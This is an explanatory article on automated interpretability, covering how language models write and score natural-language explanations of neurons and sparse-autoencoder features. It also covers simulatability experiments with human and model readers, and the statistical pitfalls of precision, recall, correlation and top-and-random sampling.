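# Scoring natural-language explanations of neurons and features with language models

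## Neurons, features and the loop that explains and scores them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts inside another language model do. The descriptions are short, often a single sentence, and a language model usually grades them as well. The practice took its present form in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The paper, from OpenAI, came with an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Nobody can check that many explanations by hand, so anyone who uses them depends on the scores.

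### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one hidden unit of this block. A neuron outputs a single number, its activation, at every token, so a passage of 32 tokens yields 32 activations, most of them typically near zero. The model whose neurons are being studied is called the subject model.

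The obvious way to find out what a neuron represents is to look at the passages that activate it most strongly, but these often have no clear theme in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

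The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because few concepts are present at once. A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that a shortage of neurons is not the only possible cause. In their example, four equally common kinds of context are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that token correctly but must guess among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds.

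### From neurons to features

If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, one can try to recover the combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this for one layer. It approximates the layer's list of activations, x, as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a number that the SAE computes afresh at every token. A direction together with its number is a feature, and f is the feature's activation. The SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main run and into 131,072 in the largest. Training pushes the sum to match x and at the same time penalises large activations, which drives most of them to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse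 autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied, fewer than 60 features are active at once.

A feature can be much more specific than a neuron. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron most correlated with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. However, Gao and colleagues reported that many of the features they found, especially in GPT-4, still respond to more than one thing.

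Researchers have meanwhile regained interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. The 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

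Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts can still contribute only one concept at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the count rose about twentyfold. The dispute matters less for scoring, because neurons and features both produce one number per token and the same procedure can explain and grade either.

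### The loop

The procedure has a fixed order, and Paulo and colleagues' version is typical. They first ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the sample, so there were no examples from which to explain them.

For each remaining feature, they drew 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active and marked the active tokens. They then gave the passages to a second language model, the explainer, and asked for a short explanation. One feature was active in phrases such as "will return", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it in one sentence as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

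A judge model then received the explainer's sentence and a mix of passages, some of which activated the neuron or feature. Using only the sentence, it predicted which passages those were. The score measured how well its predictions matched the recorded activations. The test used passages the explainer had not seen because a sentence can fit the examples it was based on but fail on others.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and showed the explainer only the 20 with the highest activations. Their judge predicted the activation on every token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In later tests, the judge only answers yes or no, about a whole passage in detection and about marked tokens in fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer only the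 highest activations tends to produce specific explanations that miss the feature's weaker activity, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce explanations too broad to mean much.

The loop is necessary because models have too many neurons and features for people to explain by hand. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need nearly thirteen working years to explain those in GPT-2 XL. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a release from Google DeepMind, includes SAEs for every layer of five models. When EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for this work, compared human and machine explanations, models explained 350 features and its human explainer explained 35. At July 2024 prices, the group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and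 $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### One feature, two wrong explanations

During the 2023 project, Leo Gao came across a neuron that responded to the phrase "don't stop" and noticed that the explanations for it were too broad. Later papers have retold the case in slightly different forms. In EleutherAI's version, a feature is active on the word "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

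Both explanations are partly right, and which scores better depends on the statistic and the test passages. Suppose the judge applies each explanation without error to a test with 20 activating passages and 80 non-activating ones. Of the activating passages, 12 contain "don't stop" and 8 contain "won't stop". Of the non-activating passages, 20 contain "stop" in some other phrase, such as "bus stop".

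Precision is the share of the passages the judge picks that activate the feature. With the broad explanation, the judge picks all 40 passages that contain "stop", and half of them activate the feature, so precision is 0.5. Recall is the share of the activating passages that the judge picks. It is 1 for the broad explanation and 12 out of 20, or 0.6, for the narrow one. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common way to combine them and is low if either is low.

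A judge that always answered "no" would be right on 80 of the 100 passages, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones, which gives that judge a score of 0.5.

AUROC suits judges that rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. When the judge answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

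Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from 1 for a perfect linear match, through 0 for no linear relation, to −1 for a perfect inverse. It can account for the strength of activations, whereas in the table each passage counts only as on or off.

| Statistic | Broad; 20 of the 80 non-activating passages contain "stop" | Broad; none of the 80 contain "stop" | Narrow; either test |
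|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

On the first test, the narrow explanation scores higher on F1 and correlation, while the broad one scores higher on balanced accuracy. On the second test, the broad explanation gets a perfect score on every measure, although it is just as wrong as before. The second test is also more realistic, because passages drawn at random from a large corpus seldom contain any given word. Gao and colleagues object that the 2023 score depends too much on recall, and that an explanation covering every "stop" does well on it. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. The same caution applies to a recent result from Tigges and colleagues, in which a judge used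 their neuron descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires in a passage, because the comparison was with random text.

The rarity of activations also makes precision hard to measure. Paulo and colleagues put the activating passages for a typical SAE feature at less than 0.01% of the relevant text. An explanation that catches every activating passage and wrongly accepts 1% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.995. But in ordinary text, with one activating passage in 10,000, it would accept about a hundred non-activating passages for every activating one, a precision of about 1%. Measuring precision directly would require a judge to read a very large number of non-activating passages, which Gao and colleagues considered too expensive with GPT-4 as the judge.

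Precision and recall swap depending on whether a paper treats the explanation or the feature as the classifier. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier that predicts the feature. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a concept, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features. For example, 81% of the Arabic feature's active tokens are in Arabic script, which is a kind of precision for the feature as a detector of Arabic but recall for the explanation "Arabic script".

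### What a score might measure

All these statistics measure how well an explanation predicts which input text activates the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates this claim about the input from the causal claim that changing the neuron changes what the model does with the named concept. The paper tested both claims for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts named in them.

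An explanation can accurately predict when a neuron or feature is active without identifying its effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or might help the model count sentences. Similarly, a perfect account of when the "stop" feature is active does not show which words it makes more likely afterwards. Some features have a clear effect but no simple description in terms of their inputs, such as one Paulo and colleagues found that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. A feature's effect can also match the inputs that activate it. When Bricken and colleagues switched off their Arabic feature in a passage of Arabic, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic characters.

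A low score may come from a poor explanation, a weak judge, or a feature that follows no pattern a person could grasp. To test for the last of these, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, dropped the explanation. Their evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that does not. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. About one feature in seven scored below 30%, which they count as not interpretable.

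They also reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must be describable in a few words. Most readers shown four passages with "don't stop" or "won't stop" and a fifth about a bus stop would spot the odd one out before they could state the rule.

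## Simulatability: testing whether people can predict a model from its explanation

In its 2023 project, OpenAI called the judge a simulator. The word comes from earlier research on whether people can understand machine-learning models, in which a model is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do. In experiments based on this idea, people read explanations of a model's behaviour and then predicted its output on new inputs. An explanation was useful if it made their predictions more accurate.

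### From following a model to predicting it

Under the strict definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. This leaves no separate explanation to test, because the model itself has to be simple enough to follow. Even supposedly transparent models can fail this test, and a linear model with very many inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton also described decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation, such as a decision tree node that represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Explanations of single neurons are meant to provide decomposability, although the method of scoring them comes from simulatability.

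Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulatability into two experimental tasks. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. In an existing test for topic models, people pick out a corrupted item from the model's true output. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted this as a form of forward simulation. Paulo and Belrose later used a very similar odd-one-out test on SAE features.

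### What explanations did for human readers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments that isolated how much explanations help people predict a model's output. In three earlier studies, people had to predict the output for the same items that had been explained to them. This can give the answer away, since some explanations include the model's predicted probability. None of those studies compared people's accuracy with a baseline in which they saw the same examples without explanations.

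The experiment used two classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were right a little over 80% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and gave the correct answer would still have scored well at predicting its output. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduced that strategy's accuracy to 50%.

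In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it, and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output on the edited version. A second round added an explanation of the original prediction. The score in both tests was the change in accuracy between rounds. One weakness of this design is that the second round also gave participants another look at the material, which may have improved their accuracy even if the explanations didn't help.

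Undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests, with 2,166 responses in all. Each test used one of five explanation methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The text and tabular columns combine the two tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine the two kinds of data. Bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

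| Method | What the participant saw | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual | Mean rating out of 7 (text, tabular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most influential features, with weights | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78, 5.36 |
| Anchor | A condition under which the prediction rarely changes | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86, 4.99 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example and the features that matter to the match | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** | 4.45, 4.20 |
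| Decision boundary | A series of edits that flips the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85, 4.61 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47, 5.10 |

Without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on text and 71% on tabular data. Only two of the twenty changes were significant, and chance alone would produce one on average if no method worked. The 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 percentage points either way, so the experiment could also have missed a moderately useful method. Combining all the explanations did not clearly help.

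An explanation can fit the case it explains without helping people predict the next one, as one film review shows. The model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and gave no reason to expect either answer. The model changed its prediction to negative. After seeing explanations, people predicted this correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

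Participants also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. Prototype explanations got the lowest mean rating on tabular data, although they were the only ones with a significant gain in the counterfactual test. On text, Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the estimate for tabular data was nearly the same. A small positive relationship is possible, but the ratings can't replace testing whether people can predict the model.

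### Explanations that contain the answer

Free-text explanations bring back the problem of giving the answer away. If a model explains its answer to a multiple-choice question by restating the answer, a reader can predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the model reached it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that corrects for this. They trained a language model, T5, as the reader, and randomly hid either the question or the explanation during training so that T5 could later predict the output from either one alone.

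For each item, they computed the gain from the explanation:

gain = (1 if the reader is right with input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if the reader is right with input alone, otherwise 0)

An explanation leaks if the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is then

LAS = ½ × (average gain where the explanation leaks + average gain where it does not)

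Suppose a reader predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly from the inputs alone and 95 with explanations, a raw gain of 25 percentage points. Ninety of the explanations leak, and on those items correct predictions rise from 63 to 90, a gain of 30 percentage points. On the ten items without leakage, they fall from 7 to 5, a loss of 20 percentage points. LAS averages the two changes with equal weight, giving +5 percentage points.

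The correction changed the results considerably. On the dataset that asks how two sentences relate logically, T5 predicted the output at least 93.7% of the time with explanations from any of the four main methods. But the methods' LAS scores ranged from −15.8 to +6.7, compared with +4.3 for explanations written by people. About 97% of the human explanations on this dataset also leaked, so leakage is not a fault in itself. When crowd workers rated the explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, and LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

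### Replacing the human reader

Hase and colleagues used T5 in place of a human reader and tested how well it matched one. Three of them predicted the model's outputs on 600 items. In 159 of these, the explanation had corrected a wrong prediction by T5. Among those 159, it also corrected the human's prediction in 50, did harm in 5 and made no difference in 104, often because the person could already predict the output from the input alone. The rank correlation between the human and T5 results was 0.29 for the gain from an explanation and 0.53 for whether the explanation leaked.

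Other work compared readers by which explanations helped them, without comparing their answers item by item. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to stand in for human readers and checked its accuracy against user studies, including Hase and Bansal's forward test. The algorithm was meant to do better with explanations that people could use than with those they couldn't.

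Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used more capable language models. They took a model's explanation of one answer and inferred from it how the model would answer other questions. For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

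For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. A reader then decided what answer the explanation implied for each, or that it implied none. Chen and colleagues defined two scores:

precision = share of the implied answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input, so that an explanation covering only a few cases could not score well by being right on those alone. Chen and colleagues let the reader abstain and measured coverage separately, as generality. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, depending on whether it explained before or after answering. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models explain the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision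 was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.01.

GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. On the yes-or-no questions, Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 between people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. People hardly agreed with one another on that task, so matching them is a low standard. Chen and colleagues kept human readers for the first task and used GPT-4 only for the second.

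Two studies from 2026 show what can go wrong when the reader is a more recent model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how a smaller model would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage, first without an explanation as a baseline, then with an explanation of the smaller model's first answer. Step-by-step reasoning from the smaller model raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the smaller model's answer by 18 to 24 points. Quoting the single most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, but having a language model rewrite that kind of evidence more fluently raised it by only about 2 points.

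To test whether the benefit came from insight into the particular model, Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any competent model.

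Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that model readers can predict a text classifier's outputs well without an explanation. The classifier was wrong on half of each test set, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, one reader scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required it to make at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of the classifier's outputs. Explanations changed the scores only slightly. In one comparison, two explanation methods both scored 0.712, although one described the class "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry and the other with words about professors and scholarship.

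Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops the reader from solving the task directly. But when Poché and colleagues tried this, the explanations that scored best just named the hidden class. A reader who learns that "Class_0" means "surgeon" can answer most questions about surgeons without learning anything about how the classifier decides.

### From a model's decision to one unit's activation

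The tests for neurons and features keep the basic idea of the experiments with people but change most of the parts.

| | Hase and Bansal's forward test | Typical tests of neurons and features |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation covers | A classifier's predictions on example inputs | The text that activates one neuron or feature |
| What the reader predicts | The classifier's output on new inputs | Activation on new passages or tokens |
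| Reader | Undergraduates | A language model |
| Test items | Half are errors by the classifier | A mix of activating and non-activating text |
| Baseline | The same reader and items without explanations | Often only the score expected from guessing |
| Score | Change in accuracy | Correlation, accuracy or AUROC |

Scoring a neuron's explanation also tests prediction on unseen cases, and it largely removes the leakage that worried Hase and colleagues. The explanation is a general statement about many passages, written without seeing the test passages, so it cannot restate the answer for any of them. However, it is used to predict only the neuron's activations, a much smaller target than the model's output. Even perfect explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL would not, by themselves, let anyone predict what the model writes next, because they would leave out how the neurons combine.

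Dropping the no-explanation baseline is easier to defend for neurons than for classifiers. Hase and Bansal's participants could judge film reviews for themselves and had seen some of the model's predictions, so they did better than chance before seeing any explanation. A judge that knows nothing about a neuron should score about 0.5 on balanced accuracy, but only if the test items give no other clues. Some test sets can be answered with rules that don't use the explanation.

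A closer match to the old baseline would show the reader examples of what activates the neuron, but no description. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) made a comparison of this kind, using SAEs trained on the embeddings that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. An embedding is a single list of numbers for a whole text, so each SAE feature, which the paper calls a neuron, has one activation per text. A small medical language model, MedGemma, then predicted whether a neuron would be active on a new text. On texts from the training corpus, the average correlation between its predictions and the truth was 0.31 when it was given example texts and 0.44 when it was given a written description. The description seems to have helped, at least for a small model that may handle a dozen long examples poorly. However, a list of distinctive words, chosen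 by a standard word-frequency formula, did just as well as the description.

The result about hidden class names is harder to dismiss. A description such as "kidney stones" attaches a concept to an anonymous neuron, much as naming the class attached "surgeon" to "Class_0". The judge then answers from its own knowledge of kidney stones. Finding the right concept for a neuron is an achievement, because nobody knew it beforehand. But on passages where the neuron and the concept agree, a correct prediction cannot show whether the description captures the neuron's exact behaviour. Only passages where the two differ can show that, such as "bus stop" for a feature that activates only on "don't stop", and random text seldom includes them. For a similar reason, Hase and Bansal chose items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling such errors.

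### Would a person understand?

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted tests without people, but thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the approach. GPT-4 matched people at deciding what an explanation implies, which is encouraging for neuron explanations because the judge has a similar job, comparing a short description with a passage. But a description in terms of a rare disease or a programming library may be enough for a language model and mean little to most people, so a high score shows at most that a reader with the judge's knowledge could use the description.

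Bouchacourt and Brison tested their descriptions of 30 neurons on five medical experts, who judged whether each neuron would be active on a given passage, using a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Fifteen passages activated the neuron and fifteen did not. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers and an AUROC of 0.92, and they classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the experts rejected a passage that activated the neuron. Weak activation may partly explain these errors. A passage counted as activating if the neuron was among its 20 strongest, and MedGemma's average predicted probability also fell from 0.45 for the top five neurons to 0.21 for those ranked 16 to 20.

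The 30 neurons were chosen at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of more than 2,300 that MedGemma had scored. MedGemma's average AUROC with the written descriptions was 0.74, but that covers all the scored neurons, so we can't conclude from the experts' 0.92 that people are better readers. Averaging five opinions also removes some individual mistakes. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% accuracy is about 73% to 98%.

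The study therefore supports only the claim that people with the right training can use the descriptions with the best automated scores. It cannot show whether people would also fail on descriptions with poor scores, or rank the neurons in the same order as the judge. Testing that would require neurons from the whole range of scores. A second group of experts, who saw example passages instead of descriptions, would show how much of the accuracy came from the descriptions.

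## Simulation scoring: predicting activations token by token

Simulation scoring, the original method from 2023, is more demanding than the later yes-or-no tests because the judge has to predict how active a neuron is at every token of a passage. Researchers have since applied it to SAE features and image models, and a 2026 method extends the idea from one neuron's activation to a layer's full activation vector.

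### From an explanation to a score

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to judge them. To get an explanation, they gave GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most, listed as a column of tokens with a whole number from 0 to 10 beside each. The numbers were relative to the neuron's highest activation. If that was 4.4, a token with an activation of 3.1 got a 7. Tokens with negative activations got a 0. According to Atkinson and Feucht, passages drawn at random worked less well for writing explanations.

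As the judge, GPT-4 received the explanation, a new passage and a few solved examples from other neurons, and predicted a level from 0 to 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues did not simply take the most likely level. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, including the numbers 0 to 10, and they used these probabilities to compute an average:

predicted activation = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

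Suppose that for the word "stop" the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to level 0, 0.2 to level 8 and 0.7 to level 10. The predicted activation is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.6. An uncertain judge can spread its probability across the levels, which gives a prediction nearer the middle of the scale.

Predicting activations one token at a time would take one run of GPT-4 per token. Bills and colleagues used a shortcut they called "all at once", which takes a single run for the whole passage. The prompt lists the passage's tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. As GPT-4 processes this list, it computes probabilities for what comes next at every position, including the positions where "unknown" stands. The solved examples start with "unknown" and switch to real numbers partway through, so a number is a plausible continuation at any point. The probabilities of 0 to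 10 at each "unknown", rescaled to add up to 1, give the prediction for that token. Each prediction is made without access to GPT-4's earlier predictions or to any text after the token. Leaving out the later text is fair because a neuron in GPT-2 has no access to it either.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

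Here aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Doubling every prediction, or adding 1 to all of them, leaves r unchanged, so the judge can use the same scale for this neuron, which peaks at 4.4, and for another that peaks at 30. If a feature is inactive on every test token, the denominator is zero, so there is no score.

The correlation is computed over the tokens of all test passages together. Averaging a separate correlation for each passage would give a different number. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) used this pooled method to recompute the scores of 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions, and matched OpenAI's published values almost to the last decimal place. A judge can get a good pooled score by knowing which passages activate the neuron, which tokens within them do, or both. Within passages, GPT-4's predictions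 for these neurons had a correlation of 0.143 with the truth. An oracle that works only at the level of whole passages scored higher than GPT-4, so a pooled score does not by itself show any skill with single tokens.

### A hundred tokens of "stop"

Take again the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test passages contain 100 tokens, and the feature's activation is 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest. A judge given the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts 1 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else. If the passages contain no other "stop", the predictions are all correct and the score is 1.0.

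Now suppose that five of the remaining 95 tokens are also "stop", in phrases such as "bus stop". The average true activation is 0.05 and the average prediction 0.10. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the number of tokens gives

covariance = 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.045

standard deviations = √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.218 and √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.300

r = 0.045 / (0.218 × 0.300) ≈ 0.69

The narrow explanation, "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", matches three of the five active tokens and scores 0.77 on either text. The broad explanation scores higher when the 100 tokens contain fewer than four near misses.

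The correlation also depends on how strong each activation is, which a short explanation seldom describes. If the five true activations were 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2, a judge that predicted 10 for all five and 0 elsewhere would identify exactly the right tokens but score only 0.88.

### Which passages the judge sees

Neurons are active so rarely that a few random passages may contain no activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, in which case it can't be used to test any explanation of the feature.

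Bills and colleagues therefore reported two kinds of score. Random-only scoring uses passages drawn at random. Top-and-random scoring adds passages drawn from those with the neuron's highest activations, and the published scores used five top passages and five random ones. The top passages guarantee some activations. They also help with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron may have a simple explanation for its strongest activations even if it has none across all text. Atkinson and Feucht describe top-and-random scores as a way to check the method on the assumption that polysemanticity is solved.

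Scoring on a mix of top and random passages is biased towards broad explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) measured this bias with an "extra labels test", which starts from the correct labels for a concept, doubles the number of positive labels by adding random wrong ones, and checks whether the score falls by at least 0.001. The ordinary correlation, computed over a whole dataset, fell for 99.9% of the vision and language neurons tested, while a top-and-random version, computed on 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones, fell for only 60%. In simulations of ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly, the figures were 100% and 44%. Sampling top passages heavily makes the correlation behave more like recall, and the few random passages rarely include one of the wrong labels.

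*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the same point as a calculation. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The test will expose this only if a passage contains "2001", and if a fraction p of all passages do, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

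1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in 1,000 mentions "2001", the chance that a test's random passages include such a mention is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, a judge that follows the explanation exactly gives it a perfect score. Raising the chance to 50% would take nearly 700 random passages per neuron.

The calculation leaves out the top passages, which might also contain near misses. For example, a passage that mentions 2000 is more likely than average to mention 2001. How often this helps the test depends on the neuron. It will help less with a case like "don't stop", because a passage containing that phrase is no more likely than others to mention a bus stop.

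The paper also measured how large the problem is, using 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test whether the neurons were active on text that fitted their explanations, it had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, and put them into sentences. To test whether the explanations covered the text that activated the neurons, it searched a large corpus for activating text and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the explanation. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the items that fitted, and the explanation covered 50% of the items that activated the neuron. Mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday.

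So the explanations contained real information, but much less than a score above 0.8 suggests. Some of the gap arises because the paper counted any activation above zero as active, while the simulation score is a correlation that depends mostly on strong activations. An explanation of a neuron's strongest activations can miss many weak ones. The paper also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship that holds across the full range of scores can disappear in a range that narrow.

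### What the 2023 scores looked like

Most of the 307,200 explanations scored badly. The average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. Scores fell in the later layers of GPT-2 XL, and fell steeply when Bills and colleagues used larger subject models. Top-and-random scores were higher than random-only scores, as one would expect from how the sample is built.

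OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the passages that activate it most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI's researchers found most of these neurons not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the neurons they did find interesting. Neurons that respond to one particular word get high scores most easily, so ranking by score tends to put the simplest neurons first.

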